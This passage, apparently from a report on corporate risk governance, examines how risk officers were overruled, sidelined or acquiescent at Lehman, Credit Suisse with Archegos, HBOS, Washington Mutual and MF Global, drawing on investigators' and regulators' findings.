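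Fuld's appointment of O'Meara also had defenders. Most of the Lehman employees whom Valukas interviewed thought O'Meara was at least qualified, and several directors said they had confidence in him. Henry Kaufman, who chaired the Finance and Risk Committee, thought O'Meara had practical experience that Antoncic lacked. Fuld called O'Meara the better and more practical risk manager. A firm can have good reasons for replacing a CRO, so a replacement alone is weak evidence of sidelining.

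Antoncic also helped reassure outsiders. In July 2007, while Lehman was leaving Archstone out of its risk figures, she came into a meeting with the SEC just after Goodman had described risk appetite as the firm's true, hard limit. According to the SEC's notes, she gave virtually the same speech. A draft presentation in her name to the rating agency Standard & Poor's that August included a promise of zero tolerance for ignoring limits. None of this shows that she knew Archstone had been left out. But by her own account she was already being marginalized, and outsiders who heard her speak that summer would not have known.

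On the law, Valukas came down on the managers' side. He looked for "colorable" claims, by which he meant claims with enough credible evidence for a court to find in their favour. He found none against Lehman's officers for their handling of risk, and none against its directors for failing to monitor it. The law of Delaware, where Lehman was incorporated, protects business decisions unless they are reckless or irrational, and no law obliged Lehman to obey its own limits. Management had told the board clearly, more than once, that it was taking more risk on purpose and had gone over the firm-wide limit. It had not told the board how long or by how much in full, or that it had decided to exceed certain concentration limits. (He did find colorable claims against Fuld, O'Meara and two later chief financial officers over misleading financial statements, which is a separate matter.)

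A director should be careful with that conclusion, because Valukas was deciding whether anyone could sue, and a risk function can be powerless without anyone breaking the law. He also found that management chose to disregard or overrule the firm's risk controls "on a regular basis".

### Why the SEC did not act

The SEC knew that Lehman was over its risk limits and that its stress tests excluded property. Lehman had joined a voluntary SEC programme for supervising whole investment banking groups. The SEC began developing the programme in 2003 and 2004 because the European Union required such supervision of firms operating there. Lehman's staff met SEC staff every month to go through the firm's risk figures, and regularly sent them reports comparing its risk appetite with the limits.

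SEC officials told Valukas that when Lehman reported an excess, their main concern was that the right people at the firm heard about it and resolved it under the firm's own procedures. They did not think it was their job to replace management's business judgement with their own.

Those procedures allowed the Executive Committee to approve a breach, and most of the Lehman staff whom Valukas interviewed thought it could also cure one by raising the limit. The people who wanted the deals could therefore also resolve the breaches, so Lehman could always pass the SEC's test. The SEC had its own reading of the limit on file from 2005, as a constraint that Lehman was not meant to exceed under any conditions. It could have held Lehman to that reading without judging what apartment buildings were worth, but it would have had to ask why a binding limit had moved.

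The SEC also had little independent information and few strong remedies. Its monitoring team did not audit Lehman's risk calculations, relying instead on Lehman's figures and on internal audits that it required the firm to perform. The SEC could withdraw some favourable capital treatment from a firm that failed to provide information, but Lehman was providing it.

The SEC's handling of Lehman fits the complaint that supervisors examine processes instead of risks, but better attention to process would also have helped. In October 2007, SEC staff wrote that they were concerned about Lehman exceeding its limits while the CRO's post was changing hands. They were nonetheless comfortable with O'Meara, who gave them more information than Antoncic had. They also took some reassurance from Antoncic staying at the firm in another job, and they could have asked her what limit she had wanted.

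## Check what the function does with its powers: Credit Suisse and Archegos

Lehman overruled its chief risk officer when she argued for lower limits, and later removed her from the post. Risk staff at Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, were in a stronger position. They knew that the bank's exposure to one client, Archegos, had become dangerously large, and the bank had the right to demand more money from it at three days' notice. But they mostly went along with colleagues who wanted to keep the client happy. When Archegos defaulted in March 2021, the bank lost about $5.5 billion.

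The client was Archegos Capital Management, a New York firm that invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. After the loss, a committee of four Credit Suisse directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Its lawyers held more than 80 interviews, and Credit Suisse published the law firm's findings on 29 July 2021 in its *Report on Archegos Capital Management*. The investigators found no fraud by the bank's staff and no gap in the design of its controls. The controls had detected the risk, and staff had been emailing each other about it for most of a year.

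It is more useful for a director to ask whether the risk function uses its powers than whether the bank has limits, reports and a committee. Credit Suisse had all three, so a director who asked only about those would have been satisfied.

### Swaps and margin

Archegos made most of its bets at Credit Suisse through total return swaps. In these contracts, the bank pays the client any rise in the price of some shares, and the client pays the bank any fall, plus interest. The client gets an owner's profits and losses without buying the shares. The bank usually buys the shares itself, so its gains or losses on them cancel what it owes or is owed on the swap. The share price then matters to the bank only if the client stops paying.

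To cover that danger, the client posts a deposit, called initial margin, at the start. The two sides also settle changes in the share price daily, through payments called variation margin. A client can leave its gains at the bank as a cushion and withdraw them at any time.

Suppose a client takes a swap on $100 million of shares and posts a deposit of 7.5%, or $7.5 million. The shares double and the client withdraws its $100 million gain. The position is now worth $200 million, and the deposit is still $7.5 million, or 3.75% of that. The shares then fall by 10%, and the client can't pay the $20 million it owes. The bank keeps the deposit and loses the other $12.5 million. If it had made the client keep the deposit at 7.5% as the shares rose, it would have held $15 million and lost $5 million. At 20%, it would have held $40 million and lost nothing.

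Archegos's swaps at Credit Suisse had static margin, a deposit that stays fixed in dollars, and typically ran for two years without a reset. With dynamic margin, the bank recalculates the deposit as the position changes.

### A client that paid less as it grew

Hwang's earlier fund settled insider trading allegations with the SEC in 2012 and pleaded guilty to wire fraud. He returned his outside investors' money, renamed the firm Archegos, and carried on with about $500 million. Credit Suisse kept him as a client, reviewed the risk to its reputation in 2015 and 2018, and set no conditions either time.

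Two teams at Credit Suisse monitored Archegos. Prime Services Risk was part of the business, and its head reported to the people who ran that business. It set margin rates for hedge funds and similar clients. Credit Risk Management, part of the independent risk function, rated each client, set its limits, and had to approve any trade that would exceed the main limit.

In May 2019 Archegos asked for lower margin on its swaps and said another bank required less. Most of those swaps were bets on falling prices, which partly offset the shares Archegos had bought with loans from another part of Credit Suisse. The bank cut the rate from an average of 20% to 7.5%. Because the new rate also applied to existing swaps, the bank returned some of the margin Archegos had already posted.

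Both teams approved the cut. They had calculated that the client's total margin would be almost three times its loss in a severe crash. They also relied on a condition that the margin rate would rise for any holding larger than two days' normal trading in that share. Archegos accepted the condition by email, but nobody put it in the formal contract or set up a way to track it. The bank never applied it, even to holdings larger than five days' trading.

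Early in 2020 Archegos switched to betting heavily on rising prices, which removed the reason for its low margin rate, but Credit Suisse kept the rate. By 1 September 2020 Archegos had $9.5 billion of positions at Credit Suisse, three-quarters of them bets on rising prices, and the average margin on its swaps had fallen to 5.9%.

### Limits that moved

Credit risk staff had two main limits for Archegos. The first capped its potential exposure, an estimate at the 95% level of how much the bank could lose, after margin, if Archegos defaulted. The second capped the loss in a scenario in which shares fell by 45% in emerging markets and Japan and by 30% in other rich countries. Archegos exceeded both limits for most of its last year.

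| When | Exposure | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure of $203 million against a limit of $20 million | The credit risk staff asked whether the margin was enough, and the business said it was comfortable |
| August 2020 | Crash loss of $847 million against a limit of $250 million | The credit risk staff agreed to use a milder crash |
| October 2020 | Loss of $799 million in another crash scenario, against a $400 million cap at the UK subsidiary that held the swaps | Senior risk managers approved a temporary cap of $900 million |
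| December 2020 | Still far above the $400 million cap | The bank moved the swaps to a second UK subsidiary with a cap of $800 million, which Archegos broke at once |
| February 2021 | Potential exposure of $46 million in early January, against the limit of $20 million | The bank raised that limit to $50 million, and the crash limit from $250 million to $500 million |

Each step had an argument behind it. The bank had changed its model for potential exposure in January 2020, and the new figures were so erratic that staff on both teams stopped trusting them. The head of the in-business team, who asked for the milder crash scenario, pointed out that Archegos held shares in large companies and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. But Archegos was at twice its limit even under the milder scenario, and it was far over its limits under both the model staff distrusted and the one they trusted.

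The last increase in Archegos's limit is the hardest to defend. In January 2021 the credit risk staff downgraded Archegos to a rating for which the bank's guidance allowed $10 million of potential exposure, but in the same review they recommended a limit of $50 million. The CRO of the investment bank approved that limit on 9 February, when Archegos was already over it. A week earlier, other staff had confirmed that the latest exposure figures, which ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, were valid.

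The bank also asked Archegos to add bets against the whole stock market, which reduced the reported exposure without removing much of the danger. Suppose a client bets $5 billion on one company rising and $5 billion on the market falling. If every share drops by 30%, the client's gains and losses cancel and the reported exposure is zero. If only that company drops by 30%, the client loses $1.5 billion. The standard scenarios moved all shares together, but Archegos had most of its money in a handful of companies.

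The bank left other clients' breaches open too. Internal auditors reported in October 2020 that it had 180 open breaches caused by clients' new trades or collateral movements, with an average age of 47 days, and 824 caused by market moves, with an average age of 100 days. Nobody had set deadlines for fixing them.

At Lehman, executives in favour of growth pushed the limits up, but at Credit Suisse the credit risk staff in New York requested the $900 million cap themselves. They argued that Archegos always paid and that a sudden rise in margin could cause "irreversible damage to the client relationship". According to the *Final Notice* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK bank supervisor, their UK colleagues noted some drawbacks but recommended approval. Nobody passed these drawbacks on to the senior risk managers, who approved the cap on the day they received the proposal.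 The cap was only $100 million below the one for major governments and for central counterparties with the top credit rating, although Archegos's rating was in the range that investors call junk.

### A committee without teeth

Credit Suisse had a warning in March 2020, when another fund, Malachite Capital Management, defaulted and cost it $214 million. The bank had earned less than $7 million from Malachite in six years. Internal auditors found that staff had not taken enough notice of breached limits, that static margin had been too low, and that nobody had used the bank's right to raise the margin at three days' notice. In response, the investment bank set up a Counterparty Oversight Committee of senior business and risk managers to decide what to do about clients who brought a lot of risk for little revenue. The investment bank's CRO co-chaired the committee.

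The credit risk staff put Archegos on the agenda of the committee's first meeting, on 29 September 2020. Members could read that Archegos might lose $921 million in a crash and had brought in $9.7 million for the bank so far that year. The head of the in-business team told them the two teams had already agreed on remedies, including higher margin on new trades. The committee decided that the credit risk staff should report any changes and that it would discuss Archegos again at some future meeting. It also asked how far the client's margin fell short of the bank's standard, but never got an answer.

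The committee could refer a client to the chief executive of the investment bank only if its members disagreed. The risk managers accepted the business's plan, so the committee never made the referral. Several members told the investigators that the discussions were collegial and lacked urgency, and one said the committee had no "teeth". The OCC's standards have a similar gap, because the duty to tell the board about a disagreement with the chief executive has no effect if the risk function has stopped disagreeing.

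### From $3 billion to $250 million

In February 2021 the credit risk staff pushed harder. On the 9th their director for hedge funds asked the in-business team for about $1 billion of extra margin, a return to the harsher crash scenario, and an exact date for moving Archegos to dynamic margin. He also asked what use the right to raise margin was if the bank would raise it only when the client agreed. The head of the in-business team replied that asking for $1 billion was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million and settled for $500 million, nearly all of which Archegos already had on deposit there.

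The next day, software engineers sent the head of the in-business team a calculation he had requested. It showed that Archegos would have to post another $3 billion in margin if its swaps came under the dynamic rules that already governed its ordinary share purchases. He told an analyst to write easier rules, with an average margin of about 15%. The analyst's version came to 16.7% and would have required about $1.27 billion in additional margin. This was a proposal to Archegos, not a margin call it had to pay. The investigators found no evidence that anyone told the credit risk staff about the $3 billion.

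Archegos received the proposal on 24 February and did not reply. The committee met again on 8 March and had 90 minutes to discuss six clients, including Archegos. Archegos's positions at Credit Suisse had grown to about $21 billion, while the next largest client in the same business had $5 billion. The members decided to move Archegos to dynamic margin within a couple of weeks and, if there was no progress by the middle of the following week, to ask it for $250 million. The bank never collected that money, which was less than a fifth of what the proposal would have brought in. None of the members could later explain how they had arrived at the number, though some thought the global head of equities had suggested it.

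### The $2.4 billion that went back

On 11 March an analyst on the in-business team calculated that moving Archegos to dynamic margin would now require $1.49 billion. He pointed out that roughly 60% of the approximately $2.5 billion in undrawn gains Archegos held at the bank would cover it. Archegos began withdrawing the gains the same day, and by 19 March Credit Suisse had paid it $2.4 billion in seven instalments. Analysts on both risk teams approved every instalment.

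The gains belonged to Archegos, so the bank could not lawfully refuse to pay them out. But it could have given three days' notice of higher initial margin and offset that margin against the gains it owed. The investigators found no sign that anyone considered this. The analysts were reassured because Archegos left at least $500 million with the bank each time. During the same two weeks, the bank let Archegos add $1.48 billion of new bets, although at a higher margin of about 21%. It also renewed $13 billion of old swaps for two years by mistake, after the in-business team had told a trader not to.

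On 22 March the media company ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, announced a sale of new shares, and its share price began to fall. Two days later another large holding, Tencent Music, fell about 20%. Credit Suisse calculated that Archegos would owe it about $2.7 billion the next morning, and Archegos said it could not pay. On 26 March the bank declared a default and began selling. It lost $5.5 billion, more than 340 times the roughly $16 million in revenue that Archegos had brought in during 2020.

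Nobody knows how much a tougher risk function would have saved Credit Suisse, and the investigators declined to estimate it. If Archegos had posted the full $3 billion, the bank's loss could have been around $2.5 billion. Archegos might instead have moved its business elsewhere, which would have saved Credit Suisse more, or run out of cash sooner. Some of the saving would have come at the expense of other banks with claims on Archegos's money. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion and Morgan Stanley about $1 billion, while Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses.

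### Why the risk staff went along

When the head of the in-business risk team died in an accident in February 2020, the executives in charge replaced him with a managing director who had spent 13 years in sales and marketing on the swaps desk and had never worked in risk. Archegos had been one of his clients for years, and he remained its main contact at the bank. The investigators noted that people can move successfully from the business into risk management, but he had to learn the job from his juniors while judging Archegos.

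In September 2020 the credit risk analyst who covered Archegos wrote to his supervisor that everyone on the in-business team he would have trusted to push back had left, and that a salesperson was now running it. The supervisor agreed, and they went back to the in-business team, which told them it was making progress. Later that month the credit risk staff raised Archegos with the oversight committee, which included senior risk managers, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone there called for urgent action.

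The independent risk function had also lost experience. Of its 94 managing directors in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021, mostly against their will. About 80% of the new managing directors were promoted from inside the bank. The staff who remained could see only a client's totals, not its individual holdings, and had to ask the in-business team to run any special test. Committees received figures that were four to six weeks old, too old for a client whose exposure could multiply within a month.

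Nobody was clearly responsible for the risk from Archegos. Two men jointly ran the business that served it, and each told the investigators that US swap clients were not his responsibility. Both received a weekly report that featured Archegos, yet both said they had no particular familiarity with the client. Their quarterly risk committee stopped meeting in 2020. The traders left credit risk to the in-business team. On the risk side, the CRO of the investment bank was also CRO of the two UK subsidiaries that held the swaps, so the bank relied on one man's judgment for approvals when it might have had two opinions.

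Staff on both sides were also afraid of losing the client. They described the right to call for more margin as a "nuclear" option, yet cited it whenever they explained why a higher limit was safe. The right shouldn't have counted as protection if nobody was willing to use it.

The investigators' account partly excuses the risk staff. Archegos probably misled the bank about the size of its positions elsewhere. It had met every margin call, even in the panic of March 2020, and in February 2021 it claimed to have $6.6 billion in free cash and spare margin. But the bank knew that its margining was out of line with its competitors', because in October 2020 Archegos told the credit risk analyst that Credit Suisse was the only one of its banks that neither used dynamic margin for its swaps nor margined them together with its shares. In February 2021, analysts on both teams also warned that Archegos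 probably held the same shares through its other banks, and the one on the in-business team added that it might have to sell if those banks all raised margin together. Nobody mentioned this at the March meeting.

Little of this reached anyone more senior. The chief executive of the investment bank and the group's CRO both recalled first hearing about Archegos on the evening of 24 March, when it was too late. The investment bank's CRO, who reported to the group's CRO, had chaired both committee discussions but apparently never mentioned Archegos to his boss. The board had one chance to notice, in December 2020, when Archegos appeared among many other names on page 47 of an appendix. The investigators did not separately discuss what the group's chief executive knew.

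### Telling acquiescence from exclusion

Lehman sidelined a CRO who objected, whereas senior risk managers at Credit Suisse had the figures, sat on the committee and had the power to refuse, but they approved. From outside, both failures look like a rising limit and a board that doesn't object. A director, auditor or supervisor can tell them apart by asking for the internal records.

| Record to ask for | Points to exclusion | Points to acquiescence |
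|---|---|---|
| Requests to raise a limit | The business asks, and the risk function objects or does not appear | The risk function writes or supports the request |
| Attendance and distribution lists | Risk staff are missing, or get the papers late | Risk staff had the figures and were in the room |
| Uses of the power to refuse | Someone used it, and someone senior reversed the decision | Nobody used it, though memos mention it as a safeguard |
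| Reasons in the risk function's own memos | The size and nature of the risk | The value of the client |

The last row is the easiest to check and probably the most telling. Risk officers can reasonably know what a client is worth, but when they argue in their own memo that being firm would upset the client, nobody is left to argue for being firm.

Credit Suisse does not fit entirely in the right-hand column. The in-business team withheld the $3 billion figure and did not ask the credit risk staff to review the proposal it sent to Archegos. In September 2020, after the credit risk staff had said that Archegos could add nothing more at existing margins, the business renewed six swaps at 7.5%, apparently without asking them. The junior people did write clear warnings and propose larger sums, but their own superiors did not press the point. To the analyst this may have felt much like being sidelined,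 although the business had not needed to remove anyone.

A risk function may also be acquiescent because the firm has sidelined people for years. When two-fifths of the senior staff have gone, mostly by dismissal, those who remain have reason to be agreeable. The investigators blamed cost-cutting and did not claim that the bank had pushed out difficult risk officers. An outsider who finds an acquiescent risk function should still ask who used to work there and why they left.

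A right to go to the board would not have helped at Credit Suisse, because the people with access did not think they had anything to report. The bank's changes after the default mostly took choices away from its staff. Under the plan, a large breach not fixed within five days would go to the executive board and then to the board's risk committee. The bank also required staff to tell the chair of that committee whenever the business appealed a risk decision to a more senior risk manager. That rule is useful only if the business had been going over the heads of junior risk staff, or might start to.

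### What the regulators found

Regulators in three countries closed their cases in July 2023. By then UBS, the other large Swiss bank, had bought Credit Suisse, so it had to deal with the penalties. The Federal Reserve (2023) fined UBS $268.5 million for Credit Suisse's unsafe and unsound management of the risk from Archegos "despite repeated warnings". The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority imposed a fine of £87 million, about $119 million, after a 30% discount for settling early. The two fines totaled about 7% of the loss.

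The Swiss regulator, FINMA, cannot impose fines. It concluded that Credit Suisse had seriously and systematically breached financial market law, and ended its proceedings by ordering improvements in the management of credit, liquidity and non-financial risks, according to FX News Group's *UBS resolves Credit Suisse regulatory matters related to Archegos*.

The UK findings are the most informative about the risk function. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the two UK subsidiaries had broken four of its basic rules, which require firms to act with skill and care, be prudent, have effective risk systems, and control their affairs responsibly. The in-business team had not challenged the business effectively, and the UK risk function had not taken enough ownership of trades that colleagues in New York arranged and recorded in London. Some UK risk staff had doubted whether the New York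 teams were up to the job, and the regulator thought these doubts should have made them more careful. It also found that the bank had raised Archegos's margin only when the client agreed.

The regulator and the bank's investigators seem to disagree about the practice of recording New York's trades in London. The investigators concluded that it had not hidden the risk, because the UK staff could see the breaches. The regulator had told the bank in 2019 and again in 2020 that the practice and its risk management needed work, and it treated the weak UK oversight as a failing. Both can be right, because the UK staff saw the risk but regarded it as New York's problem.

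### Who the investigators left out

The investigators were frank about people in the middle of the bank and said much less about those at the top. They criticized senior managers in the investment bank, up to its global head of equities, CRO and chief operating officer, without naming them. About the levels above, they mostly found that nobody had told them. A footnote records that the investment bank's chief executive had helped to establish the oversight committee after the Malachite loss, received no specific updates from it, and did not recall following up. The investigators describe years of staff cuts as a main cause, but they do not ask who decided on the cuts in the risk function or whether the group's CRO had warned against them. Not having been told is a weak defence for executives who were responsible for the system that should have kept them informed.

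The investigators also wrote little about legal duties. They said the staff had not engaged in fraudulent or illegal conduct, and their findings and recommendations deal with competence, culture and process. Although the UK subsidiaries held nearly all of the swaps, the investigators did not assess anyone's conduct under the UK's regime for senior managers, which makes named individuals responsible for particular parts of a bank. Two years later the UK regulator examined much the same facts and found four breaches by the firms.

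A committee of the bank's own directors commissioned the report and published it while regulators were still investigating and the bank was considering how to recover money from Archegos. The lawyers had three months, and accusing named executives of breaking the law would have required a different kind of investigation. The report still contained far more damaging detail than most banks ever release, and the UK regulator drew on it repeatedly. The bank dismissed nine people and imposed about $70 million in financial penalties on staff, including some members of the committee. A reader can rely on the report for what the risk staff knew and did, but not for a judgement on the people who ran the bank.

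### The end of Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse survived the Archegos loss, raising new capital and continuing for two more years. On 19 March 2023, after customers had withdrawn huge sums, the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would take it over. The Bank of England noted that the UK case covered only January 2020 to March 2021 and was unrelated to the takeover.

In a December 2023 report on the collapse, FINMA blamed the bank's poorly executed strategy, along with repeated scandals and management errors that had lost it the trust of clients and investors. A year later, a Swiss parliamentary commission of inquiry held the bank's directors and executives responsible for years of mismanagement and found that they had resisted FINMA's attempts to intervene. The Archegos investigators had mostly spared them. Archegos was one of the scandals that wore down trust, but most of the withdrawals came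 more than eighteen months after the default, so a risk function that had stopped the loss might not have saved the bank.

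## Find out what happened to those who objected: HBOS, Washington Mutual and MF Global

An outsider can learn little about retaliation from mass departures like those at Credit Suisse, but can learn more when one person objects to something specific and then loses the job. Lehman moved Antoncic to another post within a year of first overruling her. Two other banks, HBOS and Washington Mutual, and the brokerage MF Global also replaced people who had objected, and all three firms later failed. Whether the firms punished these people for objecting and whether the objectors could have prevented the failures are separate questions that need separate evidence.

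### Paul Moore at HBOS

Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS, which failed in October 2008 and became part of a competitor, Lloyds. Paul Moore, a barrister and former partner at the accounting firm KPMG, was HBOS's head of group regulatory risk in 2004. He checked whether executives were complying with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the UK's financial regulator at the time. He reported to the chief financial officer, Mike Ellis, and did not run the whole risk function, though some later accounts say he did.

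Moore's main dispute was with the retail division, the old Halifax. In 2004 his team reviewed its sales culture and concluded that it had outrun the division's controls. *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (van Deventer, 2009) reprints his account, a memorandum to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Moore says he told the board to consider very carefully how much the division could sell "without putting customers and colleagues at risk", and that the company secretary left this out of the minutes. When Moore queried the omission, Ellis wrote back that HBOS did not keep verbatim minutes and that he thought the minute was fine.

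The full report was also missing from the papers for the audit committee, a group of non-executive directors, so Moore sent it round late. Ellis complained that this made it look as if HBOS was "making an issue of it when we're not". He had a point about procedure, since the directors already had access to the document. But the committee's chairman, Tony Hobson, thanked Moore and, by Moore's account, said he now understood how serious the issues were. Ellis also reprimanded Moore for suggesting that someone in his job needed a direct line to the non-executives.

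In the autumn of 2004 HBOS created the post of group risk director, above Moore's, and chose Jo Dawson for it. Several people then gave differing explanations of what was happening to Moore. Most of the dates below come from *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the FCA and PRA, the two regulators that replaced the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The last two entries come from an FSA statement (2009) and from the journalist Ian Fraser, who covered a later parliamentary inquiry.

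| When | Who | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2004 | Ellis, to the FSA | Moore would stay and report to Dawson |
| 10 November 2004 | James Crosby, the chief executive, to the FSA | Moore had agreed to leave |
| Undated | Crosby, in writing, as Moore quotes him | The decision was "mine and mine alone"; Moore had lost the confidence of key executives and non-executives |
| April 2005 | KPMG, after a review for HBOS | The quality of Moore's relationships with senior people was "a key factor" |
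| February 2009 | The FSA | Moore left as part of a restructuring |
| Evidence to the parliamentary inquiry | Crosby | He had not fired Moore, whose role had "become redundant" after a routine restructuring |

On 8 November, two weeks after Ellis's briefing, HBOS told Moore that he was being made redundant. A redundancy abolishes a job whoever holds it, but the reason KPMG gave was about Moore himself, and the plan that Ellis described kept the job. The plan may have changed simply because Crosby decided that Moore and Dawson could not work together. KPMG found that they had had a difficult relationship for some time. But some of the difficulty probably came with Moore's job, because his team had to oversee advisory sales, which Dawson had run.

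### The review that supported HBOS

In December 2004 Moore told the FSA that HBOS had dismissed him for doing his job well and raising concerns, and that Dawson was not fit for her job. The FSA delayed her approval, and HBOS's audit committee hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG interviewed 28 people over about 80 hours, including Moore, Crosby and the non-executive directors.

KPMG largely supported HBOS. It found that Moore had strengthened his team but had not cleared up confusion about its remit, and that his relationships had deteriorated during 2004. It saw no evidence that HBOS had dismissed him for "performing his job too well". It considered the process for choosing Dawson appropriate and found nothing to suggest that she was unfit. The FSA questioned KPMG about the report and closed the case.

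There are good reasons to take KPMG's review seriously. Crosby complained to KPMG that its staff had interviewed "far too many people for far too long" and had been needlessly hostile, which suggests the review was not a whitewash. KPMG told the FSA that the non-executive directors had criticized Moore so openly that the case against him was largely incontestable. Those directors had less reason than the retail executives to resent his questions.

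But KPMG was also HBOS's auditor, and one of the two partners on the review had once worked in the same team as Moore. The FCA and PRA called the choice of firm inappropriate even by the standards of the time. The FSA had wanted HBOS to get Moore's formal consent to the choice but did not press the point. Moore later said he had not objected at the outset. The Herald reported that he told the parliamentary inquiry the FSA never asked him to respond to KPMG's findings. He also says that KPMG failed to interview key witnesses, and that HBOS settled his unfair dismissal claim soon after his lawyers challenged the report.

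The written praise Moore received in the same weeks is hard to reconcile with the criticism. On 30 November 2004, three weeks after HBOS had told him to go, a main board director wrote of "an excellent year all round", and Hobson, a non-executive, added that the feedback was very positive for Moore and his team. Moore chose which extracts to quote, and people are often kind to a departing colleague. Even so, an outsider should give these extracts more weight than opinions collected after the dispute began.

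Moore has also suggested that the FSA may have felt constrained because Crosby sat on its board. Crosby resigned as the FSA's deputy chairman in February 2009, the day before The Independent's *FSA was concerned about HBOS for years* reported that the FSA rejected Moore's allegations. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that Crosby had improperly influenced the supervision of HBOS.

The official findings don't settle why HBOS dismissed Moore. The FCA and PRA examined how the FSA had handled his allegations and thought it had mostly acted properly. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, in *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013), condemned the bank's leaders as a group. According to *Case study*, a summary by the law firm Bright Law, the Commission described the risk function as a "cardinal area of weakness" under directors who had made their careers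 in other parts of the bank. Moore was therefore broadly right about the bank.

### Three risk directors in three years

Dawson came from sales and had never worked in risk. Crosby told the FSA that she had to succeed in order to use the post as "a launch pad for a more senior role", and she moved on after about a year. Dan Watkins replaced her for 18 months, followed by Peter Hickman, and neither had a background in risk. HBOS had earlier asked a headhunter to find outside candidates, but once the FSA had accepted a favourable review of the bank's controls by another accounting firm, PwC, its managers chose someone internal, partly to save money.

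HBOS defended these appointments by arguing that a capable manager could rely on specialists. KPMG agreed that a risk director did not need technical skill in every kind of risk, and Dawson said she had a strong team, including a former partner from a large consultancy. HBOS's argument depends on the specialists staying, but the three most senior and qualified people responsible for risk at the bank had all left by the end of 2005. They were Ellis, who retired in late 2004, Moore, and Angela Smith, the head of financial and operational risk.

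Early in 2004 the FSA raised HBOS's capital requirement from 9% to 9.5% because of weak controls. In December, after PwC's review, it removed the increase, citing its confidence in the "calibre and expertise" of the audit and risk functions. Moore left the same month. The FSA went on relying on PwC's assessment even though the people PwC had assessed were leaving.

### What happened to the colleagues who stayed

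Moore told the Treasury Committee that people were too afraid to speak up, and the parliamentary commission that risk and compliance staff faced "threatening and unpleasant" behaviour, according to City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned*. He also says he heard second-hand that KPMG's audit partner thought Moore had a "death wish" after he complained to the audit committee about resistance to challenge.

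Smith's conduct doesn't quite fit this account. In March 2005, a few months after HBOS dismissed Moore, she told the FSA that senior managers gave little priority to improving risk management in the business, that the board had deliberately kept resources short, and that appointing Dawson was a further obstacle. FSA staff noted that Smith had wanted Dawson's job, which might explain why she "came across so negatively". They took her concerns seriously but did little to investigate them. Smith left HBOS later that year, having "failed to settle" under Dawson, who planned to manage Smith's four direct reports herself.

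So Moore's dismissal did not silence his closest colleague, but she left too, and the FSA discounted her warning because she was a disappointed candidate. A regulator could discount almost any senior objector's warning for the same reason, since the people who know enough to object often wanted the top job.

As the specialists left, relations with outsiders became easier. An FSA briefing in 2006 described Watkins as "very sound and easy to deal with", and Hobson called him the best head of risk he had seen at HBOS. Meanwhile, the group's credit risk committee typically raised lending limits when the corporate division reached or broke them. Late in 2008, working-level risk staff thought the bank was setting aside too little money for bad corporate loans, but they had difficulty persuading senior managers, who by then included the group risk director.

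No document shows that these staff held back or gave up because of what had happened to Moore. The main explanation is turnover, as HBOS kept filling the top risk post with people who were new to the field and due to leave soon.

### Two risk chiefs at Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual (WaMu) was one of the largest mortgage lenders in the United States, and its collapse in September 2008 was the country's largest bank failure. James Vanasek became its chief credit officer in 1999 and its first chief risk officer in 2004, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. By his own account in *Statement of James G. Vanasek* (2010), he retired in December 2005.

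His successor, Ronald Cathcart, had spent more than twenty years managing risk at Royal Bank of Canada, Bank One and CIBC, as he told the subcommittee in Cathcart (2010), *Statement of Ronald J. Cathcart*.

Both men testified that the bank had ignored their warnings about its lending, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Former WaMu risk officers say warnings were ignored*. WaMu made eight times as much from selling a subprime loan (a loan to a borrower with weak credit) on Wall Street as from selling a traditional fixed-rate loan. The subcommittee also found that WaMu had sold investors securities containing loans in which its own staff had detected fraud. Asked whether there was a moment when he knew the bank was in trouble, Cathcart suggested that the trouble had built up gradually.

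Cathcart testified that by early 2008 senior managers had isolated him so completely that he took the problem to a director, and that the chairman fired him within weeks. The subcommittee's report gives conflicting dates for his time as risk chief. One passage gives 2005 to 2007, and another, about the subcommittee's findings on the regulator, gives 2006 to 2008. The first would put his exit before the conversation that he thinks led to it.

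Kerry Killinger, the chief executive, told the senators that he accepted responsibility for the bank's performance and was deeply saddened by what had happened. The Los Angeles Times' *WaMu executives testify before Senate, defend their job performance* reports that he and other executives defended their records. In his written statement (Killinger, 2010), he pointed to solid financial results over most of his 18 years in charge. Those results are a fair reply to a charge of incompetence, but they do not answer the risk officers' complaint, because risky lending usually looks profitable until the loans fail.

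An outsider can learn almost nothing from Vanasek's departure, since people often retire for ordinary reasons. It is more useful to know that two experienced risk chiefs, one after the other, described the same problem. A firm can plausibly attribute one objector's complaints to personality, but that explanation is weaker when the next person in the job makes the same complaints.

### Michael Roseman and the limits at MF Global

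MF Global was a US futures broker whose chief executive, Jon Corzine, had been governor of New Jersey. In 2010 he was building up a large bet on European government bonds. The firm bought bonds and borrowed against them until they matured, an arrangement known as repo-to-maturity. If a bond pays 4% and the loan costs 1.5%, the firm earns 2.5%, or $2.5 million a year on $100 million of bonds, as long as the government repays.

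The firm also has to survive until the bond matures. If the bond's price falls, the lender can demand more cash as security at short notice. An extra 5% on $4.5 billion of bonds would be $225 million.

Michael Roseman, the chief risk officer since August 2008, had begun his career as an aerospace engineer, as he says in Roseman (2012), *Statement of Michael K. Roseman*. He raised his concern in October 2010, when the bet was approaching $4 billion, according to AP's *Former MF Global official says he warned Corzine* (2012). He spoke to Corzine again, then to the executive committee of the board, and finally to the full board. A staff memo from the House Financial Services Committee (2012) sets out what followed:

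- The board approved limits of about $4.5 billion and agreed to look at them again in February or March 2011.
- At the end of January, MF Global told Roseman that Michael Stockman would replace him. Roseman withdrew from his duties and concentrated on the handover.
- On 1 March, Stockman wrote to the board in support of raising the limit from $4.75 billion to $5.8 billion until the end of the month, after which it would fall to $5 billion.

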